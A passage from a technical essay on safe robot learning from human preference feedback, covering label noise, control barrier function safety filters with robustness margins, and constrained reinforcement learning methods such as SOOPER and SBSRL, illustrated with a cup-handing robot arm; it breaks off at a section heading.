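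Borderline cases are even harder for people to judge. *SafeCasa* (2026) had two people label robot episodes and removed 80 that had needed extra notes, including ones where it was unclear whether the robot's behaviour was safe. Removing them makes sense for a dataset that needs consistent labels, but a learning arm needs to keep such cases, because the handovers that people find hard to classify are probably the ones closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe that it has to learn.

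People also disagree about which trials are unsafe. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), a study of automated driving, found that untrained people gave noisier safety labels, and it recommends using several annotators trained on examples. A person at home with a robot arm is usually the only annotator and has had no training. The arm would have to hand them something roughly to demonstrate what counts as a rough handover.

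Li and colleagues list the noise in their users' labels as a limitation of the ROIAL study. They expected labels to be noisier than comparisons because users must remember every earlier gait to label consistently, but only the last two to make a comparison. The order of the gaits and the user's experience may also have affected the labels.

Repeating some trials is one way to measure how consistent people's judgments are. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, people new to ankle exoskeletons rated about ten settings and then rated them all again, so the researchers could check whether the answers matched. The method assumes that a person's sense of comfort stays the same during the session, which may not be true for a beginner.

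Two different labels for the same settings may also both be right. In the pendulum experiment, one of the starting settings failed in CrashPBO's run but worked in EUBO's, because of noise and a different starting position. A handover can vary in the same way if the person reaches differently. A force sensor would help show whether the second handover was rougher or the person had changed their mind.

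The algorithms differ in how well they tolerate mistaken judgments. ROIAL's formula allows for some wrong labels, and C-GLISp can override comparisons that contradict the rest. In SABRE, a single wrong label permanently eliminates the true safety rule. CrashPBO multiplies errors, so a person who wrongly reports a crash after ten acceptable handovers adds ten false comparisons. The CrashPBO paper reports that its users were consistent and leaves the effect of unreliable feedback to future work.

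These mistakes matter less if the arm chooses only from handovers that its force sensor has already certified. Crash reports can then remove handovers from that set but never add any. A false report may remove a handover the person would have liked, and a missed report may let the arm repeat an unpleasant one, but neither weakens the guarantee on force. There is still no guarantee that the arm won't frighten people, so someone who startles easily may have to be startled a few times before the arm learns to avoid the handovers that startle them.

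## What does a control barrier function guarantee when people choose the goal or tune the filter?

A safety filter checks every command just before the motors carry it out, so it can react if a person leans forward halfway through a handover. Certifying the arm's settings beforehand can't account for that movement. Many filters use a control barrier function. People's comparisons can weaken its guarantee if they are used to tune the filter, but not if they only set the arm's goal.

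### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Suppose the gripper must stay at least 0.3 metres from the person's face. The control barrier function is

h = distance − 0.3

which is positive when the gripper is far enough away, zero at the boundary and negative when it is too close. The safe set contains every state where h ≥ 0. The filter's job is to make this set *forward invariant*, which means that an arm that starts inside the set never leaves it.

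The filter could do this by forbidding any motion that lowers h, but then the arm could never approach anyone. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describe the less restrictive condition that most methods use:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The gap can shrink at most at a rate proportional to its current size. With α = 2, an arm 0.5 metres from the face has h = 0.2 and may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second. At 0.35 metres, h is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1 metres per second. At 0.3 metres the limit is zero. h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so the arm needs at least 0.69 seconds to get from 0.5 metres to 0.35.

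The filter solves a small optimization problem at every control step. If u₀ is the velocity that the learned controller commands, and n is the direction pointing from the face to the gripper, the filter finds the velocity u that

minimizes ‖u − u₀‖² subject to n·u ≥ −α·h

When the face is still, n·u equals dh/dt. With a single constraint, a short formula gives the filtered velocity. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to filter commands for thousands of simulated robots at once. If u₀ already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes only the part of the velocity along n. At 0.5 metres, if the command is to move at 0.8 metres per second towards the face and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the face to 0.4 and keeps the sideways speed at 0.3.

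The reward does not appear in this problem, so the separation argument applies. If the reward model has learned only that "faster is better", the commanded speed may be 2 metres per second, but the arm will still approach at 0.4 metres per second.

### What has to be true

The arm must be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. Suppose an engineer raises α to 5 to make handovers faster. At 0.6 metres, the filter then allows a speed of 1.5 metres per second. If the arm can slow down by at most 3 metres per second each second, it needs 37.5 centimetres to stop but has only 30. With α = 2, the filter would allow at most 0.6 metres per second, and the arm could stop within 6 centimetres. Strictly, h is a control barrier function only if, at every safe state, some command within the arm's limits meets the condition. Finding such an h is one of the main difficulties the survey describes.

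The filter also has to account for the person's movement. Suppose they lean in at 0.3 metres per second when the arm is 0.35 metres from their face. If the filter allows the gap to close at no more than 0.1 metres per second at that distance, the arm has to back away at 0.2 metres per second. A filter that treats the face as still would let the arm keep approaching. If the arm can retreat at no more than 0.5 metres per second, no filter can keep the arm a safe distance from someone who lunges at 1 metre per second.

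The optimization problem may have no solution. This could happen if the person in front leans in while a carer stands just behind the arm, because each constraint then requires the arm to move towards the other person. *FAITH* (2026) points out that the standard filter does not then define a least harmful action. The engineer has to decide in advance what the arm should do, and any choice will break a constraint.

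Control steps must also be short enough. With α = 2, an arm that updates its command 20 times a second loses at most 10% of h per step, but one that holds a command for more than half a second could cross the boundary before the next check.

Even if all of this holds, the guarantee covers only what h describes, so the filter protects the face but not the hand. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured how often simulated quadrotors broke limits that the filter protected and limits that it didn't. On the two hardest flying tasks, quadrotors using their main method never broke a protected constraint. They did break some other limit, such as one on speed or tilt, in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps, about as often as quadrotors trained with no safety method.

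A small increase in weight can leave a robot unable to correct itself. In the same study, Kushwaha and Biron made the quadrotor 5% heavier, and it broke the altitude limit in every episode of both tasks. Its thrust could vary by only 10% either side of hovering, and the extra weight used up half of that. Giving the filter a far more accurate physical model made no difference. A robot arm usually has more strength to spare, but engineers should still test its braking with a full cup as well as an empty one.

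### Margins for disturbances and bad measurements

Real arms don't follow velocity commands exactly. The *input-to-state safe* version of the filter allows for this by demanding a surplus. In this example the condition becomes

n·u − φ ≥ −α·h

so every approach speed limit drops by φ metres per second. (In general, the engineer multiplies φ by the square of how strongly commands affect h, which is 1 here.) If the difference between commanded and actual velocity never exceeds δ, the theory guarantees that

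h ≥ −δ²/(4αφ)

With α = 2, φ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 metres per second, the right-hand side is −0.025. The gripper can therefore come at most 2.5 centimetres inside the boundary. If that is unacceptable, an engineer can draw the boundary 2.5 centimetres further out or raise φ.

Measurement errors need a different correction. If the camera places the face 2 centimetres further away than it is, the basic filter keeps the gripper 30 centimetres from the wrong point. The *measurement-robust* version uses the measured position and subtracts two margins:

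n·u − a − b·‖u‖ ≥ −α·h

The margin a covers the error in h. The margin b grows with speed, because an error in the face's position is also an error in the direction to avoid, which matters more when the arm moves fast. For a measurement error of at most ε, the theory gives minimum values of a = α·ε and b = ε/0.3 in this example, or 0.04 and 0.067 when ε is 2 centimetres.

An engineer can use both corrections together, at a cost in speed:

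| Filter | Limit at 0.5 m | Limit at 0.35 m | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.40 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.30 m, if nothing is wrong |
| With disturbance margin | 0.35 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.275 m |
| With measurement margins | 0.34 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.30 m |
| With both | 0.29 m/s | 0.01 m/s | 0.275 m |

In the last row, the arm almost stops at 0.35 metres, so the cup never reaches the person's hand if they hold it 0.33 metres from their face.

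### When learning moves the robot away from its model

Engineers often fit the filter's model of the robot to data, then set the margin to cover 95% of the model's errors. Kushwaha and Biron found that this margin can cover far fewer errors once the robot starts learning. On one quadrotor task, it covered about 95% of errors for the controller that had collected the data, but typically 31% for controllers that the robot learned later. In the worst quadrotor case, it covered 3%.

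The original controller had nearly always given the same command in the same situation, so the data could not separate the effect of the command from the effect of the situation. The fitted model predicted that controller's flights well even though it had one motor's effect backwards. When learning changed the commands, the model's predictions went wrong.

This is a problem for a robot that learns from comparisons, because a person who prefers unusual handovers can lead the arm to the commands where the fitted model's predictions are worst. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the model's errors no longer holds.

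Recalculating the margin for the new controllers worked poorly because it made the margin 5 to 13 times as large, leaving too little thrust to satisfy some altitude constraints reliably. Adding much more random variation to the commands during data collection worked better, raising typical coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. For the arm, engineers would have to collect this more varied data before anyone stands in front of it.

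Kushwaha and Biron also propose testing the finished controller and filter together. If at most 1 of 100 fresh episodes is unsafe, the engineer can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future episodes will be, without assuming anything about the model. This result applies only to a fixed controller under the test conditions. An arm that updates its behaviour after every comparison would need another 100 test handovers each time, so the test makes sense only once learning has finished.

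### People judge the motion they see

A filter also changes what people are judging. Suppose the arm makes two handovers, one with a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second and one with 0.8. Within 0.5 metres of the person, the filter reduces both to the same speeds, so the person feels almost no difference and chooses more or less at random. A reward model trained on the commanded speeds will then rate 0.8 metres per second as highly as 0.5 for this person, even though they have never experienced a handover at 0.8 metres per second within that distance.

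The error does no harm unless an engineer later relaxes the filter, or the person sits further back and the arm actually moves at 0.8. The simplest precaution is to fit the reward model to the motion the arm's sensors recorded instead of the motion the controller commanded.

That corrects the reward model, but the controller that learns from it has a related problem. The filter turns many unsafe commands into the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward and the controller can't tell a command that is slightly too fast from one that is far too fast. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In a cart-and-pole task, Kushwaha and Biron found that this stopped learning completely in 4 of 10 runs. In one of those runs, the filter had turned 55% of the possible commands into a single action.

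A filtered robot can also learn a task without learning to avoid danger. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot with a filter on to reach a goal near an obstacle. It learned to reach the goal, but its value estimates were high even for positions inside the obstacle. When the researchers removed the filter, the robot drove straight through the obstacle, and so did a real robot with the same controller.

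Yang and colleagues put numbers on a similar effect. They trained simulated robots to cross a space full of obstacles and tested each method in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When its filter was removed, a robot trained with one did worse than a robot trained without one. The penalty in the last row lowers the reward when the learner's command breaks the safety condition and when the filter has to change the command a lot, which encourages the learner to choose safe commands itself. Kushwaha and Biron also added a penalty of this kind, and all four of their stalled runs recovered.

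Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid robot without a filter. It walked around obstacles when its commands would have led it into them, and climbed stairs 0.3 metres high. They left the filter out because noisy state estimates make one hard to use on hardware. The filter should stay on near a person's face, because a 92.7% success rate is not a guarantee.

The penalty can also conflict with what a person wants when the reward comes from them. Someone with limited reach might like the cup to come as close as the filter allows, but the penalty discourages the arm from going to that boundary. When Markgraf and colleagues tested a task whose best route ran close to obstacles, the penalty made performance slightly worse for one of their two learning algorithms. The penalty's weight also matters. In Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs, a weight of 0.3 restored learning fully, but with a weight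 of 1, one run recovered only partly.

Guerrier and colleagues had more success when they gradually removed the filter during training. By the end, their robot reached the goal, avoided the obstacle, and could find its way out after a collision. But it learned this by being allowed to hit the obstacle, which is acceptable in simulation but not when the obstacle is a person's face.

### Does a filter limit how good the robot can become?

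*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not prevent a robot from learning to perform as well as the best safe policy. The theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, which changes a command only if that command would take the robot to a state from which it might be unable to stay safe. With such a filter, every learning algorithm stays safe throughout training. An algorithm that would normally converge still does, and its final performance matches that of the best safe policy.

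Only the safety part of the theorem carries over fully to a robot that is still learning its reward, because it holds for any sequence of policies, whatever makes the policy change. The other two parts assume a fixed reward, but each new comparison changes the reward model. Once people stop giving comparisons, the whole theorem applies again, though it guarantees only the best safe behaviour as measured by the reward model.

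The distance filter isn't perfect in this sense either. At 0.5 metres, an arm that can brake at 3 metres per second squared could be moving at 1.1 metres per second and still stop in time, but the filter with α = 2 allows only 0.4. If the person prefers 0.6 at that distance, the filter will never let the arm move that fast. But a perfect filter would let the arm rush towards someone's face and brake at the last possible moment, which few people would like. How early the arm should slow down is partly a matter of taste, so it makes sense to let people adjust the filter.

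### Safety-Aware LineCoSpar: tuning the filter from comparisons

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) did this with a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to a goal. Their filter combined both robust corrections, and they used people's feedback to tune all four of its numbers (α, φ, a and b). They describe this as the first use of preference learning to tune a controller based on control barrier functions.

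The filter corrected the robot's forward speed and turning rate 20 times a second. Its h was the gap between robot and obstacle, minus a term that was largest when the robot faced the obstacle, so the robot could raise h by turning away or backing off. A separate controller moved the legs to follow the corrected commands, and φ had to account for that controller's errors.

In each iteration, the robot tried three settings of the filter. The user said which runs they preferred and labelled each run "safe" or "unsafe". The algorithm, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, then searched along a random line through the best setting so far, as the exoskeleton algorithm LineCoSpar does. It skipped settings that failed ROIAL's region-of-interest rule. With λ = −0.5, the value used here, a setting can pass that rule with up to a 31% chance of being unsafe, according to the model.

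Cosner and colleagues accept this risk because they regard an unsafe run as undesirable, not catastrophic. Some version of the filter is always running, and any positive values of the four numbers give it some robustness. Their judgement is fair for a small robot that moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second among fixed obstacles.

The user worked through 30 iterations in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, or 120 runs in all. On hardware, learning continued until the user was satisfied. The settings changed at each stage:

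| Setting | α | φ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated for the worst case | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0651 | 0.485 |
| Preferred after simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Preferred after laboratory runs | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Preferred after outdoor runs | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The worst-case setting kept the robot safe in simulation, but the robot made no progress towards the goal. The preferred settings took it between the obstacles. Cosner and colleagues report only minor safety violations during the simulated search. They also tried the final setting on other arrangements of obstacles and show those runs in a video, but they give no success rate.

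The experiment shows that a person without a formula for the reward can get a useless filter to work in a manageable number of runs. The paper doesn't compare the result with what an expert could have achieved in 120 runs by tuning the filter by hand, and it reports feedback from only one user.

### Which guarantee is left after tuning?

The robust filter's theorem requires a and b to be at least as large as their calculated minimums. Going by the table, the minimum for b is 0.485, and the preferred settings are far below it. But the paper may have printed the worst-case values of a and b in the wrong order. In simulation, Cosner and colleagues shifted the measured obstacles by 0.1 metres, and with α = 2 their formula for that error gives a minimum for a of at least 0.2, not the printed 0.0651. If the two values were swapped, the minimum for b is 0.0651.

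Either way, the theorem doesn't apply. The search capped b at 0.05, so the user couldn't have chosen a setting that met the requirement.

A weaker guarantee remains if the robot knows exactly where the obstacles are. In that case, a and b only make the filter more cautious than necessary, and h still never falls below −δ²/(4αφ) despite disturbances. But α·φ fell from 2.4 in the laboratory to 0.5 on the grass, so the same tracking error could take the robot 4.8 times as far past the boundary. Rough ground probably also makes tracking errors larger.

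The tuned margins still cover small measurement errors. The minimum for b is proportional to the measurement error, so if 0.0651 is the minimum for an error of 10 centimetres, the final b of 0.02 covers an error of about 3 centimetres. The laboratory setting, b = 0, gives no guarantee when there is any measurement error.

All of this assumes the filter can find a solution. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) note that Cosner and colleagues did not formally account for the limits on the robot's speed, so the filter's problem could become unsolvable and the robot unsafe. Cosner and colleagues counted such cases as unsafe and reduced the commands to the permitted range, but a reduced command may no longer satisfy the safety condition.

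Instead of the theorem's guarantee, the user has evidence from trials in which the robot succeeded. That evidence covers only the errors that occurred in those trials. The simulated obstacles were always shifted in the same direction, so a setting that works with that shift might fail with the opposite one. The theorem covers every error up to the stated size, including ones nobody has seen, which is why its margins are so large.

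The way the algorithm combines feedback also limits how well it can learn about safety. It uses one reward for both the comparisons and the labels, and assumes that every unsafe run is worse than every safe one. But a user may well prefer a run that brushed past an obstacle to one in which the robot never moved. The comparison then contradicts the labels, and the learned reward has to be a compromise between them. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software toolbox for this family of algorithms, treats labels as noisier than comparisons, so the compromise would favour the comparison.

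### Giving people a choice without losing the guarantee

The cup-handing arm can use the same feedback more safely by setting α from the person's comparisons and recalculating a and b from the formula each time α changes.

Suppose the camera error is at most 2 centimetres and an engineer limits the arm's overall speed to 0.6 metres per second, slow enough for it to brake in time even with α = 5. When the gripper is 0.35 metres from the face, raising α from 2 to 5 with the measurement margins in place increases the filter's speed limit from about 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second. The handover is much faster, and the gripper still never comes within 0.3 metres of the face. If comparisons could set a and b to zero, the arm would also speed up, but it could end up 28 centimetres from the face while the camera measured 30.

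If the arm is still too slow with the full margins, a better camera will help. Both minimums are proportional to the measurement error, so halving the error halves them. In the quadruped experiment, reducing the error might have achieved some of what the user achieved by tuning, and the theorem would still have applied.

Janwani and colleagues let people influence a filter in another way. Their filter relies on a *backup controller*, a simple manoeuvre such as stopping or turning as fast as possible, which engineers design to work within the robot's limits. At each step, the filter predicts the result of starting the manoeuvre now and restricts the command so that the manoeuvre remains safe to use. The guarantee therefore accounts for the limits on speed.

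A cautious backup manoeuvre can block motions that the driver wants, so researchers gave a tracked robot several backups and trained a neural network to guess from the driver's commands which one would suit the driver. The network learned from examples the driver had labelled and reached 97% accuracy during training. A wrong guess may frustrate the driver, but engineers designed every backup to be safe.

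An arm could offer a similar choice between freezing, drawing back and lowering the cup. Someone who is alarmed when the arm freezes near their face could teach it to draw back instead, as long as the arm switches only to a manoeuvre that is safe from its current position. The engineer would still set the distance the arm must keep.

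## What can constrained reinforcement learning promise while the reward model keeps changing?

Constrained reinforcement learning limits danger while the robot is learning what to do, whereas a safety filter corrects commands that another part of the robot has already chosen. The robot looks for the policy that earns the most reward while its accumulated cost, a measure of danger, stays below a limit. This method suits behaviour that a few adjustable settings can't describe, such as what the arm should do when someone hesitates halfway to the cup.

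The usual solution to this problem offers no protection during learning, and a changing reward model makes it worse. Two algorithms from 2026 can keep the expected cost within its limit in every handover, however the reward model changes, but their proofs rely on assumptions about the robot that no one has fully verified on hardware.

### A price on danger

The formal version of the problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the robot observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward r and a cost c. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. One complete run is an *episode*, which for the arm is one handover. The task is to

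maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. Most methods fold the constraint into the reward. They give each policy the score

reward − λ × cost

and search for the policy with the highest score. The number λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as a price on danger. After each round of trials, the method adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d))

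The price rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, at a speed set by the step size η.

Suppose the arm can hand over an object carefully, with reward 1 and cost 0, or fast, with reward 3 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0.2. With λ = 2.5, the careful handover scores 1 and the fast one 0.5, so the arm chooses the careful one.

But λ then falls from 2.5, because careful handovers cost less than the limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), a system for training large robot policies, uses a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. With those values, λ falls by 0.01 per round and reaches 2 after 50 rounds. Below 2, the fast handover scores higher, so the arm switches to it and λ rises by 0.04. From then on, the arm uses the fast handover in about one round out of five. Its average cost equals the limit of 0.2, but each fast handover costs five times the limit. Real learners change their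 policies more gradually, which makes these swings smaller but doesn't rule them out.

### Safe at the end, in every episode or at every step

The weakest promise is that the policy will meet the limit on average once training has finished. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for these problems promise only this, and may break the limit while they learn. This promise is acceptable if the robot trains in simulation and people encounter only the final policy, but it is little use when the training data are people's comparisons of real handovers.

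A stronger promise is that every policy the robot runs during learning has an expected cost within the limit. In the example, this rules out the fast handover from the start. But the limit still applies to an average, so a policy that hurts one person in five has an expected cost of 0.2 and satisfies it.

The strongest promise applies to every step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) adds up only the amounts by which the cost exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 25 newtons, a step at 40 counts as 15 over, and steps below the threshold cannot cancel that excess. Under the episode-level constraint that the paper uses for comparison, a single step at 10 newtons would cancel it.

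To keep this promise, the robot must recognize states that are still safe but may leave it no way to avoid danger, such as moving too fast to brake. Xiong and colleagues find these states by working backwards. They mark the unsafe states, then repeatedly mark any state where every available action might lead to a marked one.

Their algorithm has no safe behaviour to start from, so it treats every state as safe until its measurements show otherwise. Its total violation after T steps grows roughly as √(S·T), where S is the number of possible states. They prove that no algorithm that reliably learns to perform well can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the average violation per step is √(S/T). If the worst possible step counts as about 1, a robot with 1,000 states and 100 steps per handover would need 100,000 handovers to bring that average down to 0.01.

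### A new reward model with an old multiplier

Suppose λ is 2.5, the arm is careful, and the robot refits its reward model to new comparisons, which doubles both rewards. The careful handover now scores 2 and the fast one scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, so the arm becomes fast. It stays fast until λ rises above 4. At 0.04 per round, that takes 38 rounds, and every handover in those rounds is over the limit. If each round consists of 16 handovers, the group size in *SafeDojo*, about 600 handovers are over the limit.

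A doubling like this can happen without the person changing their mind. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 2 corresponds to preferring the fast handover 88% of the time, and a difference of 4 to 98%. If the person answers more carefully after the first half hour, the whole reward scale will stretch. It will also stretch with a Gaussian process, whose estimates are close together when there are few comparisons and spread as more arrive. The cost is still in its old units, so the penalty for danger is now too low relative to the reward.

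Rescaling the rewards after every refit solves this particular problem. *SafeDojo* does something similar for each group of 16 attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread, then does the same for the costs, so doubling every reward has essentially no effect.

Rescaling doesn't help when a refit changes which handover ranks first. Suppose the early reward model wrongly rates the careful handover above the fast one. The arm never breaks the limit, so λ falls from 2.5 to zero over 250 rounds. New comparisons then correct the ranking, and the fast handover becomes attractive just when danger carries no penalty. With the original rewards of 1 and 3, λ needs about 50 rounds to climb back to 2.

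After every refit of the reward model, an engineer could let the multiplier λ converge in simulation before the arm moves again. This works to the extent that the simulated costs are accurate. The alternative is to make the safety decision without relying on the multiplier.

### A policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a policy that is already safe but not very good. For the arm, this could be an engineer's slow, gentle handover. The robot also learns a model that predicts how its state will change after each command and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

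Before each command, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of executing the command and then following the safe policy to the end, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the total is below the limit, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, it switches to the safe policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the cost limit for one handover is 1 and the arm has used 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The model predicts a further cost of 0.3 if the arm makes one more fast movement and then finishes gently. With an uncertainty penalty of 0.1, the total is 0.8, so the arm makes the movement. If the movement is unfamiliar and the penalty is 0.4, the total is 1.1, so the gentle policy takes over.

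The safety proof is by induction over steps. The safe policy meets the limit from the starting position, so the robot can switch to it immediately. Whenever a command passes the test, the robot can carry it out, then finish with the safe policy and still meet the limit. If a later command fails, the robot can therefore switch at that point. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode of learning.

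This test does not use the reward, so the separation argument applies and the reward model can change at any time. Wendl and colleagues also combined the test with a standard constrained learner that has no guarantee of its own during training. The combination stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

SOOPER's second theorem, that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero, does depend on the reward. It measures the shortfall against a single fixed reward function, and the main proofs assume for simplicity that the robot knows this function. An extension covers rewards that the robot has to learn, but it requires valid error bars on the reward of every action in every state, which comparisons between whole handovers don't readily provide.

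#### How SOOPER learns without a multiplier

SOOPER avoids λ in training as well. It trains inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the safety test would fail. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there on. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch to the safe policy whenever it can do better by staying within the limit. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the learner's training no longer reflected the switch, and it kept incurring high costs.

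This final reward also suits rewards learned from comparisons, which don't determine the rewards' overall level. In some earlier methods, the engineer chose the final reward by hand. If it were always zero, adding 5 to every other reward would push the learner to prolong episodes, and subtracting 5 would push it to end them early. In SOOPER, the constant is also included in the final reward, so it cancels out.

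#### What SOOPER assumes, and what it did on a car

The safe policy has to meet the limit under every model of the robot that is plausible at the start. The theorem also requires a known bound on the complexity of the robot's behaviour, much like the norm bound that engineers can't supply for SafeOpt, and assumes that anything unpredictable is Gaussian noise around a fixed rule. In a handover, "the robot's behaviour" includes the person's behaviour, which can change as they get used to the arm. No amount of caution about noise accounts for that change.

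The uncertainty penalty can be very large if the engineer follows the theory. With seven state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1, error bars three standard deviations wide and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before), the formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by about 10,800. An uncertainty of 0.0001 in one step would then add more than 1 to the predicted cost and use up the arm's entire limit. Wendl and colleagues varied this multiplier in a simulated task with a cart and a pole, and found that higher values made the constraint hold more reliably while lower values gave better performance.

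SOOPER was tested on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe starting policy came from a simulator. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted for more than a light touch. Over five repetitions, the learned policy earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. A second experiment, whose starting policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, had similar results.

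The car ran a version with neural networks, which replaces the proof's error bars with the disagreement among several networks. That disagreement normally grows in unfamiliar situations, but the networks all learn from the same data and can all make the same error. Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor shows how a fitted model can look accurate until learning changes the commands, and a new reward model may change them a lot.

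### Checking each policy against many possible robots

SOOPER relies on one model and a penalty. SBSRL, from Vignola and colleagues, draws many random models of how the robot might respond to commands. It accepts a policy only if the predicted cost is below the limit by a margin in every model. As data come in, it restricts each model to the range the data still allow.

If there are enough random models, at least one is almost certainly very close to the real robot, and the margin covers the remaining difference. A policy that passes on all the models therefore passes on the real robot too. By the theorem, this holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ for every accepted policy in every episode, so people can change the reward as often as they like without affecting this guarantee.

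"Enough" can be a very large number. The theorem requires at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ)))

models, where n is the number of state variables, B is the complexity bound and φ grows as the match has to become closer. With δ = 0.05, n = 7, B = 1 and φ = 1, the answer is about 109,000. With B = 2, it is about 4 billion.

Even these figures are generous, because φ = 1 would allow quite a loose match. For a handover of 100 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, one model has to match the real robot to within about 0.0000002 in every variable. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case and say far fewer models are enough in practice. They used 30 in simulation and 5 on hardware.

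In simulation, the 30 models were enough to keep the average cost within the limit in every episode on two tasks that involved swinging a pole upright. Checking only the average model led to violations on both tasks.

#### The multiplier comes back

Finding the accepted policy with the highest reward requires solving a constrained optimization problem, which Vignola and colleagues solved only approximately. In the main simulations, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward if a policy broke the limit on any model. On hardware, they used a method related to the multiplier method. Both methods weigh cost against reward, so if the reward model's values double overnight, the solver could choose a policy that fails the check, which the theorem doesn't cover.

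I think this matters more for learning from people than the number of models does. A simple precaution is to test the chosen policy on every model again before the arm moves, and to run the known safe policy if the chosen one fails. SOOPER doesn't need this step because it tests each command as the robot runs, whatever the solver did beforehand.

#### Exploring only when necessary

SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. Each policy must pass through states whose uncertainties add up to at least a certain amount. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the robot runs it. Exploration ends once no accepted policy meets the requirement.

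By then, the model is accurate for every accepted policy, whatever its reward. By the second theorem, the final policy is within a chosen distance of the best one the robot could reach by small, safe changes. This result seems to hold even when the reward model changes, since every episode must collect its share of information regardless of what people currently prefer. As with SafeOpt, the robot may be unable to reach a better policy because unsafe policies lie in between.

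The hardware test used the same kind of race car. Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 measurements with a safe but mediocre policy, then ran 75 episodes of learning, three times. The reward improved and the cost stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. They say that their theorems do not cover the neural-network version used on the car.

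The limit on the car was 15 units of collision energy, chosen to allow minor contact with the tyres. Both car studies also report costs averaged over three or five repetitions, so a single run could have exceeded the limit even if the average did not. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure safety when the robot might hit tyres, but an engineer would want to see the worst episode if it might hit a person's face.

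### Exploring before anyone states a preference

If the reward is going to change, the robot could ignore it at first. In *reward-free exploration*, the robot learns how the world responds to its actions and only later receives a reward, from which it computes a policy without further trials. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) shows how to do this under a cost limit.

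The SWEET method needs a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known amount κ. The robot runs only this baseline until its model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost, plus a bound on the model's error, stays within the limit, and picks the one with the highest model uncertainty. Exploration ends when the uncertainty is small even for that policy.

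The robot can then take any reward, and even a new cost limit, and compute a near-optimal policy within that limit. The whole process succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The error bound covers all possible rewards at once, so the risk of failure does not grow each time a person changes the reward.

For the arm, this would mean learning how force depends on its movements before anyone compares handovers. The reward model could then change after every comparison without affecting the guarantee. People would still have to feel some handovers to compare them, but the arm could choose those from policies already known to stay within the limit. However, the guarantee concerns the reward model, and a policy that is optimal under that model can still be unpleasant for the person.

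#### How can safe exploration teach a robot about unsafe policies?

A robot that explores under one limit can learn enough to plan under another, which may permit policies it was never allowed to try. The proof mixes a dangerous policy with a safe baseline. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the baseline's expected cost is 0.01, and the dangerous policy's is 0.81. A robot that runs the dangerous policy in one episode out of 20, and the baseline in the rest, has an expected cost of exactly 0.05. If the robot's model were badly wrong about the dangerous policy, it would also be noticeably wrong about the mixture. Exploration has already removed large errors about everything within the limit, including the mixture, so the model can't be badly wrong about policies that exceed the limit.

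Under this guarantee, exploration can count as "safe" even if the robot occasionally makes a dangerous handover, as long as the average stays within the constraint. A robot near people would also need a force limit or a safety filter, and the filter would stop it from learning about some of the policies that the theorem covers.

#### What "nearly no additional" means

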